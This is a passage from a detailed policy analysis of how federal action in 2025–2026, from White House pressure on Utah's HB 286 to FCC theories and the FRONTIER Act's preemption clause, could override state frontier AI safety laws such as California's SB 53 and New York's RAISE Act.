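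Another agency might have a better claim than the FCC to collect information. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department tried to make frontier developers file reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry. Bullock knew of no comparable power that the FCC could use. But a Commerce reporting rule would do little to displace SB 53, because a company could file reports with Commerce and still publish the framework that SB 53 requires.

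### What a lawful FCC standard would do to SB 53

If Congress or the courts gave the FCC this power, its disclosure standard would threaten SB 53 more than anything else in the December order, because it would cover the same developers and documents. The FTC's theory concerns model outputs, and a funding condition leaves the law in force unless the state agrees to the terms.

The effect of an FCC rule would depend on whether it set a floor or a ceiling for state requirements. Suppose the rule required large developers to report serious incidents within 30 days, and a company determined on 1 March 2028 that a critical safety incident had occurred. New York would require a report by 4 March, California by 16 March and the FCC by 31 March. Under a floor, the company could satisfy all three by reporting by 4 March. Under a ceiling that barred any different or additional state requirement, it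 could wait until 31 March. The clause that lets California accept a federal standard for incident reports would not avoid the conflict, because the federal rule would be weaker than California's.

The FCC might also get much of the effect of a ceiling without explicitly setting one. If it said it chose a 30-day deadline to give companies time to investigate before reporting, a developer could cite *Geier v. American Honda* to argue that a shorter state deadline obstructs that purpose.

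| State duty | FTC's deception theory | FCC standard with a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | No conflict; the duty adds disclosure | Overridden |
| Transparency report | No conflict; the duty adds disclosure | Overridden |
| Internal-use summaries | Not affected | Probably overridden |
| Incident reports | Not affected | Overridden unless they match the federal rule |
| Ban on misleading statements | Largely matches federal law | Depends on the wording |
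| Whistleblower protection (California) | Not affected | Probably survives |
| Registration (New York) | Not affected | Depends on whether registering counts as disclosure |

California would lose nearly all of SB 53's transparency requirements. It would probably keep the parts most likely to have survived the 2025 moratorium, mainly the whistleblower protections and the planned computing cluster.

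## Political pressure on state legislatures

The White House can ask state legislators to drop a bill without the legal authority a federal agency needs to override a state law. In February 2026 the White House opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah, and the bill died. Two months earlier, while President Trump was preparing his executive order, New York's governor had proposed replacing the RAISE Act with the text of SB 53. Federal pressure probably mattered in Utah, but industry lobbying and the governor's own preferences better explain the change in New York.

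### Utah's HB 286

Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced Utah's Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act (HB 286) in January 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, and its strictest requirements applied only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Those running a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued. Apart from the child protection plan and broader whistleblower rights, the bill closely followed SB 53.

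A House committee endorsed Utah's HB 286 by 8–0 on 27 January, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent out a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), in which it said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable." The memo gave no legal reason and threatened no penalty. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had also urged Fiefia in several conversations over the previous two weeks not to move the bill forward. A source told Axios that the officials had suggested no changes that would make it acceptable.

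Accounts differ on how the bill failed. Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the Senate. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the House majority leader moved to "circle" (postpone) the bill days after the memo. The legislative log in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows instead that the House circled the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo, and never sent it to the Senate. The House returned the bill to its Rules Committee on 3 March and killed it three days later by striking the enacting clause. Fiefia has since said that he withdrew the bill.

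The memo therefore cannot have caused the postponement, but the conversations could have, because they began around the start of February. The House could also have postponed the bill for an ordinary reason, such as a pending amendment. Better evidence of White House influence is that the House never took the bill up again. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters the week after the memo that he understood the administration's concerns. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (Cabrera, 2026) quotes him objecting to states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security." HB 286 regulated companies and gave the federal government no instructions, so his objection does not describe the bill well.

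Eight days after the memo, the House voted 68 to 1 for another Fiefia bill, HB 438, which would have required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and banned the chatbots from promoting suicide or self-harm to them. The White House is not known to have opposed that bill. House members were willing to regulate AI and to support a Fiefia bill, so White House opposition is the most likely reason that HB 286 never got a vote in the House. The comparison is imperfect because the two bills covered different subjects, and Republican leaders in Utah were more reluctant to regulate how companies develop AI.

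HB 438 then failed in the Senate, 12–15, according to PRIA's *H.B. 438* (2026), even though the Senate majority leader co-sponsored it. HB 286 might have failed there even without the memo. Utah did enact another AI bill that session, HB 276, which covers fake intimate images and labels showing where digital content came from. The governor signed it on 24 March, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

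The White House also contacted Florida legislators about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter piece critical of the administration. In a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), Republican state lawmakers objected that officials were pressing legislators "in Utah and other states" to abandon AI safety bills. The administration had said it would not target state laws that protect children, but it opposed all of Utah's HB 286, including the child protection plan.

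### Fiefia's primary

Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the 23 June primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088 (69.5 percent), according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). He had criticized AI companies' political spending during the campaign.

Voters had other reasons to replace McCay. Two other prominent Republican legislators lost the same night, including the Senate president, Stuart Adams, who had helped approve an unpopular data center. McCay blamed his loss on high prices and on a bill he sponsored that put about $1 billion in subsidies into professional hockey in Salt Lake City, outside his district (Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026)). A lobbyist told the Tribune that McCay had also lost conservative voters by pushing to change the state flag. Fiefia said he heard most often about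 affordability, growth and protecting children online. An analyst quoted in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* credited Fiefia's fundraising and hard work.

The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary easily, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

### The rewriting of the RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did not act on the RAISE Act for six months after the legislature passed it in June 2025. On 9 December she sent back a redline that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with language nearly identical to SB 53. Legislators refused to simply copy SB 53 and negotiated some of their provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to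 BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, 9 December | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | Spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Not covered separately | Not covered separately |
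| Release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol | Framework describing the company's approach | Framework describing "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk |
| Incident report | 72 hours, including for evidence of increased risk | 15 days | 72 hours, but with SB 53's narrower definition of an incident |
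| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the legislature included it in the RAISE Act so that the law would cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

The new definition of a large developer matters most for startups that spend heavily before they earn much. Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2×10^26 operations and has $40 million in revenue. Under the bill the legislature passed, it would have needed a full safety protocol, and the state could have stopped it from releasing a dangerous model. Under the final law, it must provide a basic transparency report and incident reports, and faces no civil penalties under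 the act.

The strongest evidence on why Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act is that she proposed what industry had asked for. By 12 November, trade groups were pressing her to reject the bill (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025)). The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Tech:NYC, the state's main tech lobbying group, wanted the bill to look more like SB 53. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued that if New York matched California, "then we've just created a national standard" (Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025)).

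Both sides were also raising money for Hochul, who faced reelection in 2026. Dayen reported in the *American Prospect* that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, held one that raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, so lobbying may not fully explain it.

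Rewriting a bill is not unusual for Hochul. By MultiState's (2025) count, she had negotiated such changes to roughly one in seven bills sent to her, more than any previous governor. Replacing an entire text is more drastic, but this rate shows that she did not need pressure from Washington to change a bill.

The case for federal influence rests on timing. The draft executive order had leaked in November, and Trump said he would sign an order the same week Hochul sent her redline. She may have expected a law identical to California's to attract less federal hostility. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later praised her for moving toward SB 53, according to Model Republic.

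Three facts count against this explanation. Following SB 53 offered little protection from federal pressure, because the leaked draft had criticized that law by name. Hochul also agreed to make the bill stricter after Trump signed the order on 11 December, restoring the 72-hour deadline and creating an office with power to write rules. And on the day she signed the bill, she openly criticized the federal government, writing that it "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" (City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025)).

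Hochul's stated reason was that the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged, as quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Samuels made almost the same argument, so Hochul's stated reason is hard to separate from the industry's request. The federal fight may have helped indirectly by making a patchwork of state laws look like a political liability. But she is unlikely to have weakened the bill out of fear of a lawsuit or the loss of federal grants.

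### Campaign money and Alex Bores

Industry donors also tried to keep Bores out of Congress. When he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its top target. The group is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Its first advertisement against Bores ran the week Hochul proposed her rewrite and claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs."

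Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, a third of the roughly $24 million it had spent on all races by then, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Super PACs with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, according to *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* in the news digest AInauten. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reports a lower combined total of about $20 million from AI groups on both sides.

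On 23 June Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, with 35.0 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39.1 percent in an early count. It is unclear whether the AI money explains the loss, because a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen Lasher as his successor. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him better known (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

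Nor did the industry get an opponent of regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on new data centers.

If Leading the Future aimed to frighten other legislators, it may still have had some success. Bores warned that the group's spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress (Newsday, 2026). The election result is a poor measure of that effect because legislators rarely announce that they have decided not to sponsor a bill. The threat is weaker for legislators who stay in state politics, since the group attacked Bores when he was running for Congress.

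AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June, with nearly $28 million from groups that favor safety rules and $22 million from the pro-industry side, according to Fortune (2026). In Utah's congressional primaries, the two sides backed candidates in different districts, and both candidates won. A group funded by Public First, which supports AI safeguards, spent nearly $880,000 on Representative Celeste Maloy. On the pro-industry side, an affiliate of Leading the Future reserved $450,000 of advertising for Ben McAdams (KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*). Anthropic had given Public First $20 million in February. A legislator who sponsored a frontier bill could therefore expect outside money to be spent both for and against them.

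### Opinion polls

Advocates of regulation cite polls with very large majorities. Model Republic, a newsletter, reported polling by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which 90 percent of Americans and 89 percent of Trump supporters wanted Congress to prioritize addressing chatbot harms to minors over preempting state AI laws. The newsletter does not include the sample size, date or exact wording. The question it describes also sets child safety against preemption, although Congress could do both in the same bill, so people who prioritized child safety did not necessarily oppose a national standard.

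Fiefia's announcement of HB 286 claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it (Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public from artificial intelligence*). A sponsor has an incentive to publish favorable numbers, and this one predates the White House memo, so it cannot show how many Republicans would have supported the bill once they knew that Trump's staff opposed it.

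Public First relies on surveys in which 80 percent of voters want the government to put guardrails on AI development even if that slows it down. KSL's report on the group does not include the pollster, sample or date. As KSL describes it, the question does not specify which government should set the guardrails, so a supporter of federal preemption could answer yes.

These figures suggest that AI regulation is popular, particularly when it concerns children. They are weak evidence about preemption, and weaker evidence about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because none of the three questions, as described, was about replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with federal law. They also don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

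### States that legislated after the order

There is little sign that the executive order frightened legislatures in other states. Connecticut and Illinois enacted frontier provisions in 2026, and Illinois legislators passed theirs almost unanimously, with Republican support. The Illinois sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent." Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in the same ABC News report that state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

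| Bill | Party leading the effort | Federal pressure aimed at the bill | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah HB 286, frontier developers | Republican | Memo and conversations with the sponsor | Died in the House, March 2026 |
| Utah HB 438, companion chatbots | Republican | None known | Passed the House, failed in the Senate, March 2026 |
| Utah HB 276, fake images | Republican | None known | Signed March 2026 |
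| New York RAISE Act | Democratic | None known before the governor signed | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Democratic | None known | Signed May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Democratic | None known | Signed July 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Democratic | Justice Department joined a lawsuit | Replaced with a narrower law, May 2026 |

The order's general threat seems to have had little effect on frontier bills in Democratic-controlled states. The only frontier bill known to have died after direct White House pressure was in Utah, which Republicans control. That fits the argument that federal pressure works best on the president's own party, whose legislators have more to lose from a quarrel with him. But a single case cannot establish this, and Utah differs from Illinois in many ways besides party. Colorado is a poor test because its leaders already wanted to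 change their law.

States passed fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The executive order may have contributed, but so may the retreat from broad bills on algorithmic discrimination, which governors had resisted before Trump signed the order.

The number of enacted laws also does not rule out a wider effect from White House pressure, because abandoned bills are hard to count. HB 286 left a record because Fiefia had already introduced it and someone gave the memo to Axios. If a White House official persuaded a legislator not to file a bill, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

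Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the 2027 session, this time as a senator. He has said that Utah lawmakers are also considering requiring independent audits. If the bill fails again without White House opposition, local opposition would look like a more important cause of the 2026 defeat. If it passes despite another White House objection, other Republican legislators will have less reason to treat such a memo as a veto.

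## Preemption bills in Congress in 2026

Congress could override SB 53, the RAISE Act and, if Utah passes it in 2027, Fiefia's frontier bill. Members of Congress and the White House proposed several ways of doing so in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The most important proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would impose federal duties much like those in the two state laws and stop states from imposing "new" ones. It is unclear whether the word "new" would spare laws already in force. The bill's Democratic co-author now wants stricter state laws to survive, and the November elections gave her party control of both chambers from January 2027.

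### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

The December order told two White House advisers to propose a federal framework that would override state laws. The White House released it on 20 March 2026 as recommendations to Congress, not a bill. It asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, on the ground that development is inherently interstate. It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for children and control over their own use of AI.

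SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers, so a statute that followed this framework would override nearly all of both laws and put little in their place. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." Republican leaders hoped to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills that could attract Democratic votes, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

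Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Republican revolt against the 2025 moratorium, released her own draft bill that week. During the moratorium fight, she had said that Congress should not block state laws before passing its own rules. Her draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would do both at once. It would impose duties on AI developers, including a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, and override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That would preempt most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cover little else, but leave generally applicable state law in place.

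### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and have licensed independent auditors check their compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft took many of its safety provisions from the California, New York and Illinois laws but defined critical safety incidents and structured penalties differently.

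In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). They would keep their general laws and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment. AI CERTs, a certification company, quotes the ban as covering "establishing, continuing, or enforcing" such laws. If that wording is right, the ban would cover existing laws, because a state can only "continue" a law it already has.

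DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three comprehensive frontier laws. The distinction between development and deployment would have complicated that result. The states would probably have lost their safety framework requirements, because a framework governs how a company builds its models. But a developer owes California a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so the state could have argued that this duty concerned deployment. It could have made the same argument about incidents involving a model already on the market.

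The federal duties and the limits on states would have expired together after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the president had signed the draft on 1 January 2027, California could have resumed enforcing SB 53 in January 2030. Congress has tended to extend temporary bans on state rules, but companies seeking an extension of this one would also have had to ask for a law that regulated them.

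On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court," according to Broadband Breakfast. That fear is reasonable because the line between development and deployment is blurred, and a company could delay a state case for years by litigating which side a duty falls on. Fiefia objected to the freeze again at the December panel, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reported.

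The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Lieu had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. The AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, opposed any preemption of state authority over AI development. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that state lawmakers had served as a backstop while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

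Obernolte and Trahan had anticipated some of this. In their Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they praised the states' work as serious but argued that AI risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties would last. A question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) added that state attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and share enforcement with the federal government, which would no longer be a "single point of failure." It compared this to the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy.

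The comparison to the Clean Air Act is a better argument for shared enforcement than for preemption. The Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants than the federal ones, but the June draft did not let them do the same for AI development.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and receive reports. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, but it covers different companies because it defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

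These developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, send the under secretary quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and register annually. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no such judgment. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk."

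The FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as New York does, but defines such incidents more broadly. It counts loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one is hurt, whereas the state laws count loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act probably would have, although it does not define loss of control and the company could have disputed what the term covers.

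A state attorney general who opted in could sue under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. This would give California a stronger penalty than SB 53 does. If a company ignored its framework for ten days and a court treated that as a single violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $1 million under SB 53 and $10 million under the federal law.

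But the US attorney general could take over enforcement. A state could not sue over violations already covered by a federal suit, and a later federal suit would pause the state's. The pause would end only if the court dismissed the federal claims without a binding resolution. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue first, settle cheaply, and possibly end California's case.

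### Whether "new" spares existing laws

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The section does not define "new" or give a cutoff date.

On one reading, an obligation is new if a state creates it after Congress passes the act, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act unaffected. This is the most natural meaning of "new", since the word would be redundant if the clause covered every state obligation. It also fits the change from the June draft, if that draft did bar states from "continuing" their laws, because the July bill contains no such verb. "Enforce" would still have a purpose, since it would stop a state from applying a law passed in violation of the act.

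There is also good support for reading the clause to cover existing laws. A ban on both adopting and enforcing laws usually reaches those already on the books, and when Congress exempted older taxes in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, it specified a date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already law by then, so a clause that applied only to new laws would not reach two of the statutes the summary names.

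"New" might also mean new compared with the federal act. A state could then keep a duty that matched a federal one but not one that went further, as under the medical device clause.

The states have the better argument on the text, and the Supreme Court now gives a statute's words more weight than its sponsors' explanations. But the question is close enough that a developer could reasonably take it to court, and Congress could settle it with one sentence in the statute.

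Even the reading that favors the states would prevent them from adding reporting or disclosure duties to their laws. OpenAI has urged California to strengthen SB 53, but the state could not do so by adding such a duty. New York's office could not use its rulemaking power to require further reports. Illinois's audit requirement would be a difficult case because the state has already enacted it but it does not apply until 2028.

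### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duty by duty

If section 9(b) does reach existing laws, it would not affect every duty in the same way.

| State duty | Area in section 9 | Effect on the state duty | Federal replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Risk disclosure | Overridden | Yes |
| Follow the framework | None clearly | Uncertain | Yes |
| Basic transparency report | Risk disclosure, in part | Partly overridden | Yes, nearly identical |
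| Summaries of risk assessments | Risk disclosure | Overridden | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | Risk disclosure | Overridden | Yes, sent to the Commerce Department |
| Incident reports | Incident reporting | Overridden | Yes, with a broader definition |
| Ban on misleading statements | None clearly | Uncertain | Narrower |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | None | Mostly survives | None |
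| Registration (New York) | Auditing and verification | Probably overridden | Yes, every year |

It is unclear whether the bill preempts the duty to follow the framework, because it defines the first area as "the disclosure by a developer" of information, and following a framework is not disclosure. California could argue that it can still penalize companies for breaking their existing frameworks, even if it can no longer make them publish frameworks. A developer would reply that the clause covers obligations "with respect to" disclosure, which is broader than obligations to disclose, and that federal law already requires compliance.

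Section 9 covers the facts in the basic transparency report only where their disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, and disclosing a list of supported languages does not. California might therefore keep that part of the report, but it would be of little use because federal law would require developers to publish almost the same list.

The ban on misleading statements matters more. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The FRONTIER Act would ban only statements in a developer's transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate or give a false impression. It would not penalize a company for misleading the public about its safety work in a blog post, though a state could still sue under its ordinary consumer protection law.

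California's whistleblower section would most clearly survive preemption, because it protects employees who speak up, while section 9 covers disclosures and reports by developers. A company might still challenge the monthly updates that a large developer must give an employee who has made an internal report. The argument, which seems strained, would be that an update could describe how the company manages a risk, and the first area includes disclosure to any "other person."

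New York makes registration a condition of developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The rule appears to require disclosure of ownership and addresses, not risk, but the bill's second area expressly includes requirements to obtain "registration" as a condition of developing or releasing a model, if they relate to reducing catastrophic risk. The bill would replace New York's rule with a federal version that carries a penalty of $10,000 a day instead of $1,000.

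The savings clauses do little to protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both acts target developers. The clauses preserve generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers," rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on state governments' own AI. The first clause would help California's nuisance claim against OpenAI, which rests on generally applicable law. In Utah, Fiefia could keep the child protection plan from HB 286 but would probably lose the safety plan and the incident reports, which would count as new law on any reading.

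### Where the bill would leave gaps

The limits on states would start before the federal duties. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the limits on states would apply immediately, because section 9 has no delayed start. The under secretary would have until 28 December 2027 to set up the channel for incident reports, and large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish frameworks and complete their first audits. If section 9 overrode existing laws, then for a year nobody could require a safety framework from a developer.

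Americans for Responsible Innovation made this objection to the bill and said the market for verification organizations would take years to develop. It also objected that the preemption clause has no end date. The July bill made the federal duties and the limits on states permanent, so states would not automatically recover their powers as they would have under the June draft.

The group also warned that a clause meant for catastrophic risk might preempt laws protecting patients and consumers. The text supports this concern. The third area in section 9 covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," including "material failure of a safety mitigation," and does not require that the incident threaten a catastrophe. The bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, except a business that only deploys one. If a state required hospitals to report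 dangerous recommendations from a diagnostic program, a hospital that bought the program would have to comply, but one that trained its own could claim that the FRONTIER Act exempted it. The heading of the third area refers to "frontier AI," which might lead a court to read the clause more narrowly.

The same definition of a developer creates a mismatch for smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models," in a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. That describes the bill's duties, but section 9 preempts state disclosure rules about catastrophic risk for developers of any size. A company that trained a model on biological data with 10^25 operations, one tenth of the threshold, would have no duties under the federal act, yet a state could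 not require it to disclose how it tested the model for help with biological weapons.

Some companies above the threshold could also lose state duties without gaining federal ones. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI development over three years. It is a large developer in California and New York but not under the federal bill, which requires $1 billion in spending, so it would no longer have to publish a framework. A company that spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over the same period would be too small for the states' heavier duties but large enough for the federal ones.

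The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so changes to the thresholds could only widen the gap. If the computing threshold rose to 10^27 operations, the federal system would no longer cover a company whose largest model took 5×10^26, and section 9 would still bar the states from filling the gap.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid the constitutional objection to the 2025 moratorium because it plainly regulates private companies. But the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a developer could challenge the Act's duty to publish risk assessments on the same grounds as SB 53's. If a court struck down that duty and left section 9 in force, neither level of government could require the summaries.

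### How groups responded to the narrower bill

Public Knowledge objected to the June draft's preemption clause but endorsed the revised FRONTIER Act, according to a press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office republished by Capitol Releases. The release attributes the narrower preemption to seven weeks of feedback. Another release from Trahan's office quotes Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praising the revision's "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added." Sponsors choose which endorsements to publish, so these releases do not show how opinion was divided.

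The industry was less supportive. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted in support on 28 July. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws once it existed. The FRONTIER Act would create such a standard, with audits that go beyond what SB 53 requires.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is mostly right. Developers would not need approval before a release, and the commerce secretary could use the emergency power to stop one only on a finding that a catastrophe is impending. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give the states the power to stop a release or require approval for one.

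The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, two weeks after the elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption," under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Politico reported that the revision would also widen the duty to report incidents and add disclosure and auditing requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop new models largely without people. Obernolte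 had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Under a federal floor, someone has to compare each state law with the federal one. If the new text kept the July bill's duties, the results for SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be mixed.

| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act, July text | Stricter rule |
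| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Federal over California; equal to New York |
| Loss of control counts as an incident | Only if it causes death or injury | Same | Always | Federal |
| Heavier duties begin at | $500 million in annual revenue | Same | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Depends on the company |
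| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned anywhere | Same | Banned in transparency reports, if knowing | State |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | Federal |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | None | California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | Depends on how long the violation lasts |

The laws can be hard to compare because neither is more protective in every case, as their penalties show. New York can seek $3 million for a company's second violation. If a court treated a continuing breach as one violation of New York law, the state's penalty would be higher than the federal one for a two-day breach, but the federal penalty would be higher after four days.

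The answer also depends on whether a court compares whole statutes or individual duties. If it compared whole statutes, it might find SB 53 weaker than a federal act with audits, licensed verifiers and emergency powers, and the federal act could then preempt all of SB 53, including the whistleblower section. If it compared individual duties, California would lose its 15-day deadline, a minor loss, but keep the whistleblower section and its wider ban on misleading statements. If Trahan strengthens the federal duties, fewer state duties would exceed them.

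The published summary, as reported, does not explain who would decide whether a state law is protective enough to keep. Congress has handled this in different ways. Under the federal health privacy law, state rules survive if they are "more stringent." A regulation defines that term, and courts apply it to particular provisions. For car emissions, California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to set its own standards, and the first Trump administration withdrew one in 2019. If Congress gave the decision to the Commerce Department, the officials whom Trump ordered to list "onerous" state laws would also judge whether to keep them. Courts would be slower but harder for the White House to control.

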